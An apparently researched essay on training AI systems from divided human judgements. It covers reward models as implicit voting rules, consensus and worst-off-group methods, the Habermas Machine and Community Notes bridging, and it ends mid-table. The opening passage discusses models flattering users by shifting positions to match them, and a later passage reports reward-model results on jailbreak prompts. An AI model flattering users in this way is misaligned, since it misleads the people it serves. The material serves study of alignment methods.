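Better judges can still improve answers to contested questions. An answer about assisted dying may describe what the law allows or what happened after another country changed its law, and raters with AI assistance can check those claims. Developers can also detect flattery without deciding who is right. A model that changes its position on assisted dying to match each user's is probably telling people what they want to hear.

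Removing the flattery is harder. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and prove that this can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They did not test it in training, and they warn that it is often hard to distinguish a neutral answer from mild agreement. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false. If a developer applied the penalty to beliefs about assisted dying, the model would learn to disagree with users on both sides.

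Even if a judge could detect every error and all flattery, it would still have to choose among honest, accurate answers that reflect different values. The correlation r then depends on whose idea of quality the judge's scores are compared with. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with one group's idea of quality and −0.2 with another's. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises quality by 1.41 standard deviations on average for the first group and lowers it by 0.35 for the second. Choosing from more answers increases both the gain and the loss.

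## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers usually pool all their raters' comparisons and train one reward model on them. The model gives each answer a single score even when some raters like it and others reject it, so training has to resolve the disagreement. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this amounts to a voting rule, even when the developers mean to stay neutral.

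### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all rivals. In elections, it is usually counted in points, with each voter giving a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

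Suppose a hundred raters judge three answers to a question. Sixty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A beats each rival by 60 votes to 40, but B gets the most points because nobody ranks it last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these raters' comparisons gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's and 1.55 higher than C's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

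The proof has three steps:

1. Training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the model predicts that B wins 65% of its comparisons and B really wins 70%, raising B's reward improves the fit.
2. All the answers face the same field of rivals, if a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. An answer with a higher reward therefore always has a higher predicted win rate.
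3. Since predicted and actual win rates match, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate, which is the Borda count.

The fitted reward model matches every average win rate but not every pairwise one. A actually wins 60% of the time against each rival, but the model predicts 42% against B and 78% against C, which also average 60%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation behind this fit to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

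This result makes it harder to say whether a model has surpassed the best human example. Suppose the best demonstrator wrote A and the trained model writes B. B has the higher reward, but sixty of the hundred raters would choose A. Further training also magnifies the effect of the small difference in reward. With β at 0.1, a model that initially wrote A and B equally often would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A.

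### How the choice of answers changes the winner

If nobody had sampled C, the raters would have compared only A and B, and A would have won by 60 to 40. Adding C changes the result without changing anyone's opinion of A or B. It helps B because all 100 raters prefer B to C, but only 60 prefer A to C.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the winner, and language models often produce them. Suppose the model writes the original three answers plus three paraphrases of A, and raters comparing two versions of A pick each half the time. A's average win rate is now 54% and B's is 52%, so A wins again. The reward can therefore depend on which answers the model tends to write, as well as on what raters think of them.

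Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Someone still has to decide what counts as close. "Abortion is wrong" and "abortion is wrong except to save the mother's life" share most of their words, but many people would consider them different positions.

The Borda result is exact only with unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models score new answers by the features they share with old ones, so changing one answer's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the reward model can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first, which Borda never does. The proof constructs a case of this failure, so it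 doesn't show how common the failure is in practice.

Seemingly routine data cleaning can also reverse the outcome. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A wins.

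### What pooled comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20 users each gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but raters vote 80 to 20 against the information, so training removes it. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because a small group with extreme preferences could dominate.

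For the same reason, a reward model can't distinguish an even split over something trivial from an even split over something important. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example in which 22 raters split evenly over two very similar summaries of a post about a road trip. An even split over assisted dying would produce the same reward difference of zero. But discarding divided comparisons isn't a good solution, because in the paper's experiments, a reward model trained on comparisons with a wide range of agreement was more accurate than one trained only on those with the highest agreement.

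Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle of the kind described earlier, which no single reward can reproduce. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which two-thirds of judgements support each preference in the cycle. A single reward fits these judgements best by predicting a tie for every pair. Making the reward model more sensitive to differences between answers can worsen the fit, because the model must then give separate scores to answers it previously treated as the same, and preferences among these answers can form cycles. On three datasets of real preferences, distinguishing answers at an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

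Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. One of the new models, which scored answers by the low end of their range, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, versus the standard model's 68.2%. Using the low end works somewhat like a consensus reward, because an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score even if its average is high. But the range doesn't show who objects to an answer or why.

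### Other rules for the same raters

A developer who doesn't want Borda's result can use another rule. The table shows the results of four rules in the example, and what the results would be if 95 raters instead of 60 put A first.

| Rule | 60 against 40 | 95 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model (Borda) | B | A |
| Majority rule | A | A |
| Worst-off group | B | B |
| Separate reward for each group | A for the 60, B for the 40 | A for the 95, B for the 5 |

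Pooling favours the compromise only while fewer than two-thirds of raters put A first. Above that share it favours A, the majority's first choice, so a developer can't rely on pooling to protect small groups.

The argument for majority rule is that most people prefer A to each alternative. Schulze voting, which one research team used to choose statements for divided groups, would also pick A. Borda gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. A paid rater who sees one pair at a time is unlikely to try this, but an organised group might.

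Majority rule gives no winner when preferences form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a rule that chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote on average. If one answer beats every rival, the mixture contains only that answer. In Dong's cycle, each answer would appear a third of the time. This represents the disagreement more faithfully than equal rewards do, but a user who asks whether to help a dying parent end their life would get advice that depended on chance.

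The worst-off-group rule tries to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If Borda points measure satisfaction, the rule picks B, which gives everyone at least 1 point, while A gives each of the forty 0 points and C gives each of the sixty 0 points. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this rule into a training method. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest.

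An experiment with film reviews shows how pooling preferences can fail a minority of raters. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews but ignored the preference for short ones, even though short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. On contested questions, it is rarely this easy to satisfy both sides.

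The method also has to compare how satisfied different groups are, which it can't do from preference comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model makes that group look better off without changing the model's predictions. The developer therefore has to choose a common starting point for the groups' rewards, and that choice can determine which group counts as worst off.

Better data would help with some of these problems. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, developers can work out which types of rater exist and how common they are from two comparisons per rater, but not from one. Developers would need to record which comparisons came from the same person.

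### Raters who change their answers

All these rules assume that raters have settled preferences. Ghafouri's group searched two public collections of ratings out of 100, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which one person had rated the same or similar material more than once.

PluriHarms asks people how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, the same person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

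In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common such ratings are overall.

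Inattention probably explains some of these inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Averaging the ratings won't necessarily remove them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so removing inconsistent raters makes the pooled rating stricter as well as more stable. The pooled rating may not become more accurate, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent without judging carefully. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

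A developer could ask each rater a few questions more than once and give less weight to answers that change at random. Removing a rater entirely is riskier because it may remove a point of view along with the noise.

### Several acceptable answers

Forced comparisons can also exaggerate disagreement. A rater who finds two answers equally acceptable still has to choose one, and the reward model then treats the other as worse. *Hidden Consensus* describes a study in Malaysia that removed this requirement. Its 20 participants came from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds. The study used 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work, each with three answers from different AI models. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them.

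For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements. The paper's simplest example is Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of these dates, although each is correct under a reasonable reading of the question.

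The 79% shows that participants were generous, but not that the accepted answers reflected distinct cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct outlooks. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for instance, all three participants accepted practical advice about office life, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

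Raters can accept two answers and still prefer one, so comparisons are still useful. A developer could first ask raters which answers are acceptable and then ask them to compare only those. That way, a slight preference between two good answers wouldn't be mistaken for a rejection of one.

### Three roles for raters

The choice of rule also depends on why the developer is asking raters. The three roles Coyne distinguishes imply different ways of recruiting people, questioning them, and treating their disagreement. The role of giving evidence has two rows in the table because raters can give evidence about facts or about a community's views.

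| Role | Suitable raters | Suitable question | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as error |
| Give evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence of a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the percentages, which are the finding |
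| Decide with authority as a public | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Settle it by a fair procedure |

Coyne recommends the factual kind of evidence for questions such as the right dose of a medicine. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter, Coyne thinks raters can extend the developer's judgement or decide with authority, but their judgements can't serve as evidence of the right answer. This last point is debatable, because philosophers who believe in moral facts could treat careful judgements as evidence about them, although they would still disagree about whose judgements are most reliable.

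Combining the roles carelessly defeats their purpose. A company can't claim that its raters represent the public if it removes those who disagree with its staff. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a fair sample of the public and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. An ordinary pool of paid contractors meets neither condition, so the developer can't justify a pooled reward as the public's decision.

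### When each target is defensible

A single tendency is easiest to defend when the developer is open about it and users can go elsewhere. A Catholic publisher, for example, could train an assistant with raters who know and accept the Church's teaching. Coyne gives two reasons that support this kind of choice. Companies have a legitimate interest in their products' output, and responsibility for harm stays clearly with the developer. Raters who share an outlook are also less likely to produce cycles or accidental compromises. People who share the demonstrators' faith might judge the assistant's answers to be better than any the demonstrators could write.

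The case is weaker for an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use, especially if its main competitors have the same outlook. The case fails if the developer presents its own preferences as the public's. Coyne compares this to laundering, because the developer keeps control while appearing to pass responsibility to the raters.

Consensus is more defensible when people who reject each other's views have to share one system that they can't easily avoid, such as a public health service. People who prefer a different answer can still accept a consensus answer as fair. Agreement between people with different outlooks is also less likely to come from a shared bias, which is part of the reasoning behind bridging scores for fact-checking notes. Neither argument supports pooling everyone's comparisons in one reward model, because with 95 raters against 5, pooling chooses an answer that the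 five rank last.

Separate rewards make most sense when an answer mainly affects the person who asks. A Muslim and an atheist planning their own funerals can receive different advice without either giving anything up. Developers could train a reward for each group and let users choose. A model could also show several groups' answers side by side, which Halpern and colleagues list as an option.

Any division into groups will misrepresent some members. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for Malays and other indigenous peoples. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A reward for each group based on its majority view would be wrong for as many as 27% of the first group and 35% of the second. Sorting people by their own choices avoids some of these mistakes, but Halpern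 and colleagues note that personalised rewards can reinforce users' existing views and narrow the information they see. Separate rewards also can't settle what the law on assisted dying should be, since a country needs one law even if each citizen has a personal assistant.

### Bland answers and minorities that are right

Critics of Borda have long complained that it favours bland options, like the family drama in the earlier example. The same complaint applies to a consensus reward. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, the answer "that depends on your values" will offend almost nobody, but it won't help the user think about the question.

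Consensus answers can be specific, however. In the earlier example of the brother who wanted a loan, both groups could accept paying a month's rent to his landlord. A developer can encourage such answers by making consensus a minimum requirement, then rewarding the answers that meet it for accuracy, detail and usefulness. This works only if the model sometimes writes a specific answer that both sides accept, and for some questions there may be no such answer.

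The objection that a minority may be right is harder to answer. If a model were trained in a society where 90% of people accept slavery, majority rule and a pooled reward would both favour answers that defend it. A consensus reward would reject those answers if abolitionists were among the included groups, but it would also reject answers that condemn slavery, because slaveholders would find them unacceptable. The model could then only describe a great wrong in neutral terms. A single tendency would do better if the developer was an abolitionist and worse if the developer was a slaveholder.

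Part of the solution is to keep factual questions out of the vote. If a minority has better evidence about how enslaved people live, raters with relevant knowledge should judge that evidence, regardless of how many people dislike the conclusion. For the moral question, a developer could apply the consensus requirement only to conclusions the model states as its own. The model could still give the minority a chance to persuade others by presenting the abolitionists' arguments in full, and abolitionists could judge whether it had presented them well.

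The model would stay neutral as long as any included group rejected the right answer. A developer who finds that intolerable has to exclude the slaveholders' views and say so. The developer can't reach that decision by consensus, because the slaveholders would never agree to it.

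## Writing statements that a divided group accepts

A consensus reward is useful only if a model can write answers that people on different sides will accept. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether a model can do this. They asked small groups of British people for their opinions on political and moral questions, then had a language model write a statement for each group. The people who disagreed also judged the statements, so this is an unusually direct test of learning from human judgement on contested questions.

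### A separate prediction for each person

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described the first system. It handled questions such as whether to renationalise the railways in five steps:

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes the question and the opinions and writes 16 draft statements.
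3. A reward model takes one person's opinion and one draft at a time and predicts how strongly that person would agree with the draft.
4. A welfare function, which is a formula for combining individual benefits into a score for the group, turns each draft's predictions into one number.
5. The group members see the highest-scoring draft and rate their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

A pooled reward model would give each draft a single score from the start. This one gives it a score for every member, so the disagreement stays visible until the welfare function combines the scores. The function is

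W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted scores and α sets how much weight the low ones get. When α is 0, W is the average. As α rises, the least satisfied members count for more, and at infinity only the lowest score matters. (At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers use the nth root of the scores' product instead.) Suppose three people's predicted scores for two drafts are as follows:

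| Draft | Scores | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the majority's side | 6, 6, 2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Compromise | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The majority's draft wins at the two lower settings and the compromise wins at the two higher ones.

The choice of α made no measurable difference. The least satisfied member was no happier when the system maximised the lowest predicted score than when it maximised the average. Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because drafts that raised the average also tended to raise the lowest score. The reward model may also have been too inaccurate to identify the least satisfied member reliably. The main tests used the average.

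A prompted model wrote the first drafts, and people wrote none of the statements used for training. Participants rated the drafts, and SFT trained the model to copy those rated highly for quality. The reward model learned from 10,434 pairs in which the same person agreed more with one draft than the other. The researchers mention demonstrations by expert writers as an alternative, but they cite Stiennon's group, who found that copying makes a model reproduce weak examples along with good ones.

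### What the first statements surpassed

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time. In a separate test, each participant rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the three other people in their group. Participants preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics the training questions had not covered.

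The people who wrote those opinions had five minutes to state their own views and were not trying to persuade anyone. They had not seen anyone else's opinion, whereas the model had seen all of them, including that of the person judging its statement. The 65% therefore shows that a statement written for a group is more acceptable than one member's personal view, which is not very surprising.

The researchers tested whether the statements succeeded simply because anyone would agree with them. They secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some statements. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, but they rated the writing quality about the same as everyone else did. The model was therefore using the opinions it received. The gap is small, though excluded members often shared views with people whose opinions the model did receive.

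Sometimes the system mainly selected a human answer instead of writing a better one. In Bakker and colleagues' example about whether the government should subsidise house prices, the chosen statement is one new sentence followed by one participant's opinion, word for word, including a remark about "a handout to the idle". Another member of that group opposed any subsidy.

The groups were also less divided than they might have been. On about half of the questions in the main test, everyone started on the same side. The researchers had removed questions they thought might provoke extreme or discriminatory views, especially where the discussion could affect groups defined by characteristics like religion, sex or sexual orientation. This precaution was reasonable, but it probably excluded some of the deepest conflicts over values.

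### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the system further and tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is known for his work on public discussion and democracy. A typical session works like this:

1. **Opinions.** About five people each spend up to five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
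2. **Drafts.** The language model writes 16 candidate statements.
3. **Simulated election.** A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner. The machine repeats the drafting and the election to produce several statements.
4. **Real election.** The participants rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks one.
5. **Critiques.** Each participant privately writes what they think of the winning statement.
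6. **Revision.** The machine uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write new statements, and the participants vote again.
7. **Final choice.** Each participant chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats every other in a majority vote, it wins. The method also works when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and B's chain back through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins, and the method in effect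 overrides the narrowest majority, which preferred C to A.

This approach has two advantages over the earlier welfare function. The Schulze method uses only the order of each person's preferences, while a welfare function has to compare how strongly different people feel, which could let someone gain influence by exaggerating. The Schulze method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which matters when a model writes 16 similar drafts. The Borda count implicit in a pooled reward model lacks this protection.

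However, under the Schulze method, a one-sided statement wins if three people out of five rank it first, no matter how much the other two dislike it. The Habermas Machine therefore depends on its drafts and critiques to produce a compromise. Bridging, which some fact-checking systems use, would instead favour a statement with support from both sides.

The critiques seem to help the minority. Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into numbers and measured where it fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough, since its placement of people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they reported.

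Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it simply because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the revised statements took them into account. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

### Who the human mediators were

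To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediator wrote a statement for the other five, who preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

The mediators were not chosen for skill at mediation. They came from the same online pool as the other participants, and the paper calls them "nonprofessional". But the researchers did train them to write effective group statements, so *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in calling them untrained. The researchers also paid them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, worth up to about half of their basic pay. The mediators therefore had a reason to try, unlike the Reddit users whose summaries OpenAI's models surpassed.

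The 56% is an average over all the mediators, so it doesn't show that the machine beat the best of them. The average would have been the same if the weaker half of the mediators had won 35% of their comparisons and the stronger half had won 53%, beating the machine. Professional mediators might have done better still, but the study didn't include any.

The human mediators also did not receive critiques from the group, so the comparison covers only first statements. The machine's revised statements were better than its first ones, but a person who could read the group's objections might have improved their own statement just as much.

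Length may explain part of the machine's advantage. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. The researchers had tried to get the mediators to write more. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

A group of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. But their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or how well they included the minority's view, arguably the most important qualities in a mediator.

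The result is thus a narrow win over briefed and motivated lay people. This is a higher standard than in the 2022 study, and the judges are well chosen, because only a group's members can say whether they accept a statement made on their behalf. Tessler and colleagues put more emphasis on speed and scale. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

### How opinions changed

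The participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage of people on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points after discussions through the machine. One person joining the larger side in a group of five usually adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to about one person doing so in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

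Reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to produce this effect. In 75 further groups, participants rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. But when a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, it converged by a similar amount. The convergence may therefore come from having a well-liked group statement, regardless of who wrote it.

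Opinions shifted towards the majority in 29% to 32% of discussions and towards the minority in 20% to 26%. On a contested question, growing agreement doesn't show that the group has found a better answer, because the minority may have given way. The researchers measured opinions straight after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

Tessler and colleagues then organised an online citizens' assembly, a meeting in which a cross-section of the public discusses policy. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such assemblies, found 200 participants representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Groups again converged, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction.

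| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the first two shifts is stronger than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change, which suggests the method has less effect on entrenched positions.

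Political bias in the machine's statements could have caused these shifts. The researchers checked whether groups moved further when more of the statements leaned towards a position, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimated effect was in the direction that bias would produce and the test covered only about 125 discussions. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that usually helps participants judge the facts, and the machine cannot check facts. If most of a group believes something false about asylum seekers, the group's statement may repeat it.

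### What the reward model added

The 2022 study compared versions of the system with and without its main parts. The table shows how often each version produced a statement that every member of a divided group at least somewhat agreed with.

| Version | Unanimous support |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, no examples | 33.8% |
| Prompted model, three examples | 31.6% |
| After SFT, one draft | 31.9% |
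| After SFT, reward model picks from 16 drafts | 40.8% |

SFT on well-rated drafts did not increase unanimity, but adding the reward model raised it by about nine percentage points. SFT improved average agreement more than the reward model did. Apparently, copying good drafts made the statements better in general, while choosing between drafts made them more acceptable to the people most likely to object. The gain from choosing came from the reward model's ability to predict what each person would accept, since a draft picked at random from 16 is no better on average than a single draft.

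Training also mattered more than size. A version of the system with 1.4 billion parameters beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about 75% of the time, although it had the advantage of learning from drafts that the larger model had written.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, in tests by the Habermas Machine's designers, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' high approval. Their small reward model also predicted people's rankings better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024. Current models might predict them better than either.

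Neither system used RLHF in the usual sense. Both used people's comparisons to train a reward model that chose between finished drafts, but not to adjust the language model that wrote them. The language model was trained by SFT on its own drafts that people had rated highly. Human judgement shaped both models, so the systems surpassed lay writers without training on any group statements written by people.

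The machine could also propose ideas that nobody in the group had written. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the first winning statement suggested that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them to, an idea no participant had mentioned. One session can't show how often this happens, but this example is a clearer case of going beyond the human examples than the statement about house prices.

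### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some political theorists object to the goal itself. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. Participants write alone, judge alone and never answer each other's arguments, whereas in a real debate people have to justify their views to others and may change their minds about what they want. The Habermas Machine uses an algorithm to collect participants' preferences and find the text they will approve of most.

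Agreement is also the only outcome that counts as success for the machine. According to Palomo Hernández, a discussion can succeed by revealing that the two sides can't be reconciled, but the procedure always ends with a group statement. Participants also could not choose which conflicts they discussed. A language model generated the questions from examples written by the designers, who then removed any questions that seemed likely to cause offence. Palomo Hernández accepts that participants could set their own questions in future.

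The name "Habermas Machine" adds to the dispute. Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas thought participants must be open to agreement but regarded consensus itself as "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar criticism by Volpe, as well as Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that faith in technical solutions takes the politics out of public decisions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts Tessler and colleagues' statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life.

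The designers say a group statement should be one part of a larger process, not a final decision. Participants' opinions also changed during the sessions, so the machine does more than count fixed preferences. But the critics are right that people never have to answer each other, and the experiments can't show what is lost as a result because they didn't compare the machine with a live discussion.

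The designers defend the approach in their 2026 paper, which they first presented in April 2025, so it is not a direct reply to Palomo Hernández. They say that "common ground" can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as a statement that the group accepts one point but is split on another. People might also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't share all of its conclusions. Private mediation could include many more people than a meeting can, and people may be more honest when nobody is watching.

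Whether this defence succeeds depends on which drafts earn the highest reward. Suppose a group splits three to two over legalising assisted dying. One draft says that everyone deserves a dignified death and protection from pressure. A second adds that three members would change the law and two would not, and explains why. All five could endorse either draft. If the reward is based on endorsement, the more honest draft gains no advantage, and the vaguer one will score higher if some members dislike seeing their disagreement in writing. The designers could reduce this risk by asking the people on each side, before any vote, whether each draft describes their position fairly, and rejecting those that don't.

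The designers acknowledge several other weaknesses. With larger groups, maximising endorsement could lead to short, bland statements. Participants might misstate their opinions to pull the result towards their side. The reward model may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would give them less influence without anyone noticing. Text on a screen is a poor way to build trust, and nobody knows how people would behave if a real decision depended on the outcome.

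To include more people, the designers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more rounds. This would make each step easier to check, but it could exclude minority views. Suppose 300 of the residents oppose a plan and are spread evenly, three to a table. If each table's statement followed its majority, their view would disappear in the first round.

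### Later work

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds on the Habermas Machine, using its published data to test methods that search for the wording most acceptable to the least satisfied group member. It scores statements by the probability a language model assigns to them given each person's opinion. This is an easy way to compare methods, but it can't confirm the original finding that real groups prefer the machine's statements.

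*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different problem, which is that people's attention limits how many can take part. A machine can combine hundreds of opinions quickly, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would make participation easier, but it would also remove much of the writing and criticism that people still do themselves in the Habermas Machine, so a group could reach agreement without its members having thought much about the question.

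## Fact-checking notes that must win over both political sides

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a scoring method called bridging. The programme seeks this agreement among thousands of strangers, compared with groups of about five for the Habermas Machine. AI systems have been able to submit notes since 2025, so there is now evidence on whether AI can outdo human writers when both political sides have to approve the result.

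### How a note earns its score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring method, which they developed at Twitter when the programme still had that name. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The method predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The terms are:

- **μ**, how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
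- **iᵤ**, how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- **fᵤ × fₙ**, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. Each viewpoint is a single number, and the product is positive when both have the same sign.
- **iₙ**, how helpful the note is once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The system uses a technique called matrix factorisation to find the viewpoint numbers that best explain who agreed with whom, without being told which raters are on the left or the right. In practice, negative numbers correspond to the left and positive to the right. In the original version, Twitter published notes that scored at least 0.40.

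Suppose 80 left-wing raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-wing raters with a viewpoint of +1 judge two notes. All are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.25.

| | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 20% | 84% | −0.40 | 0.35 |
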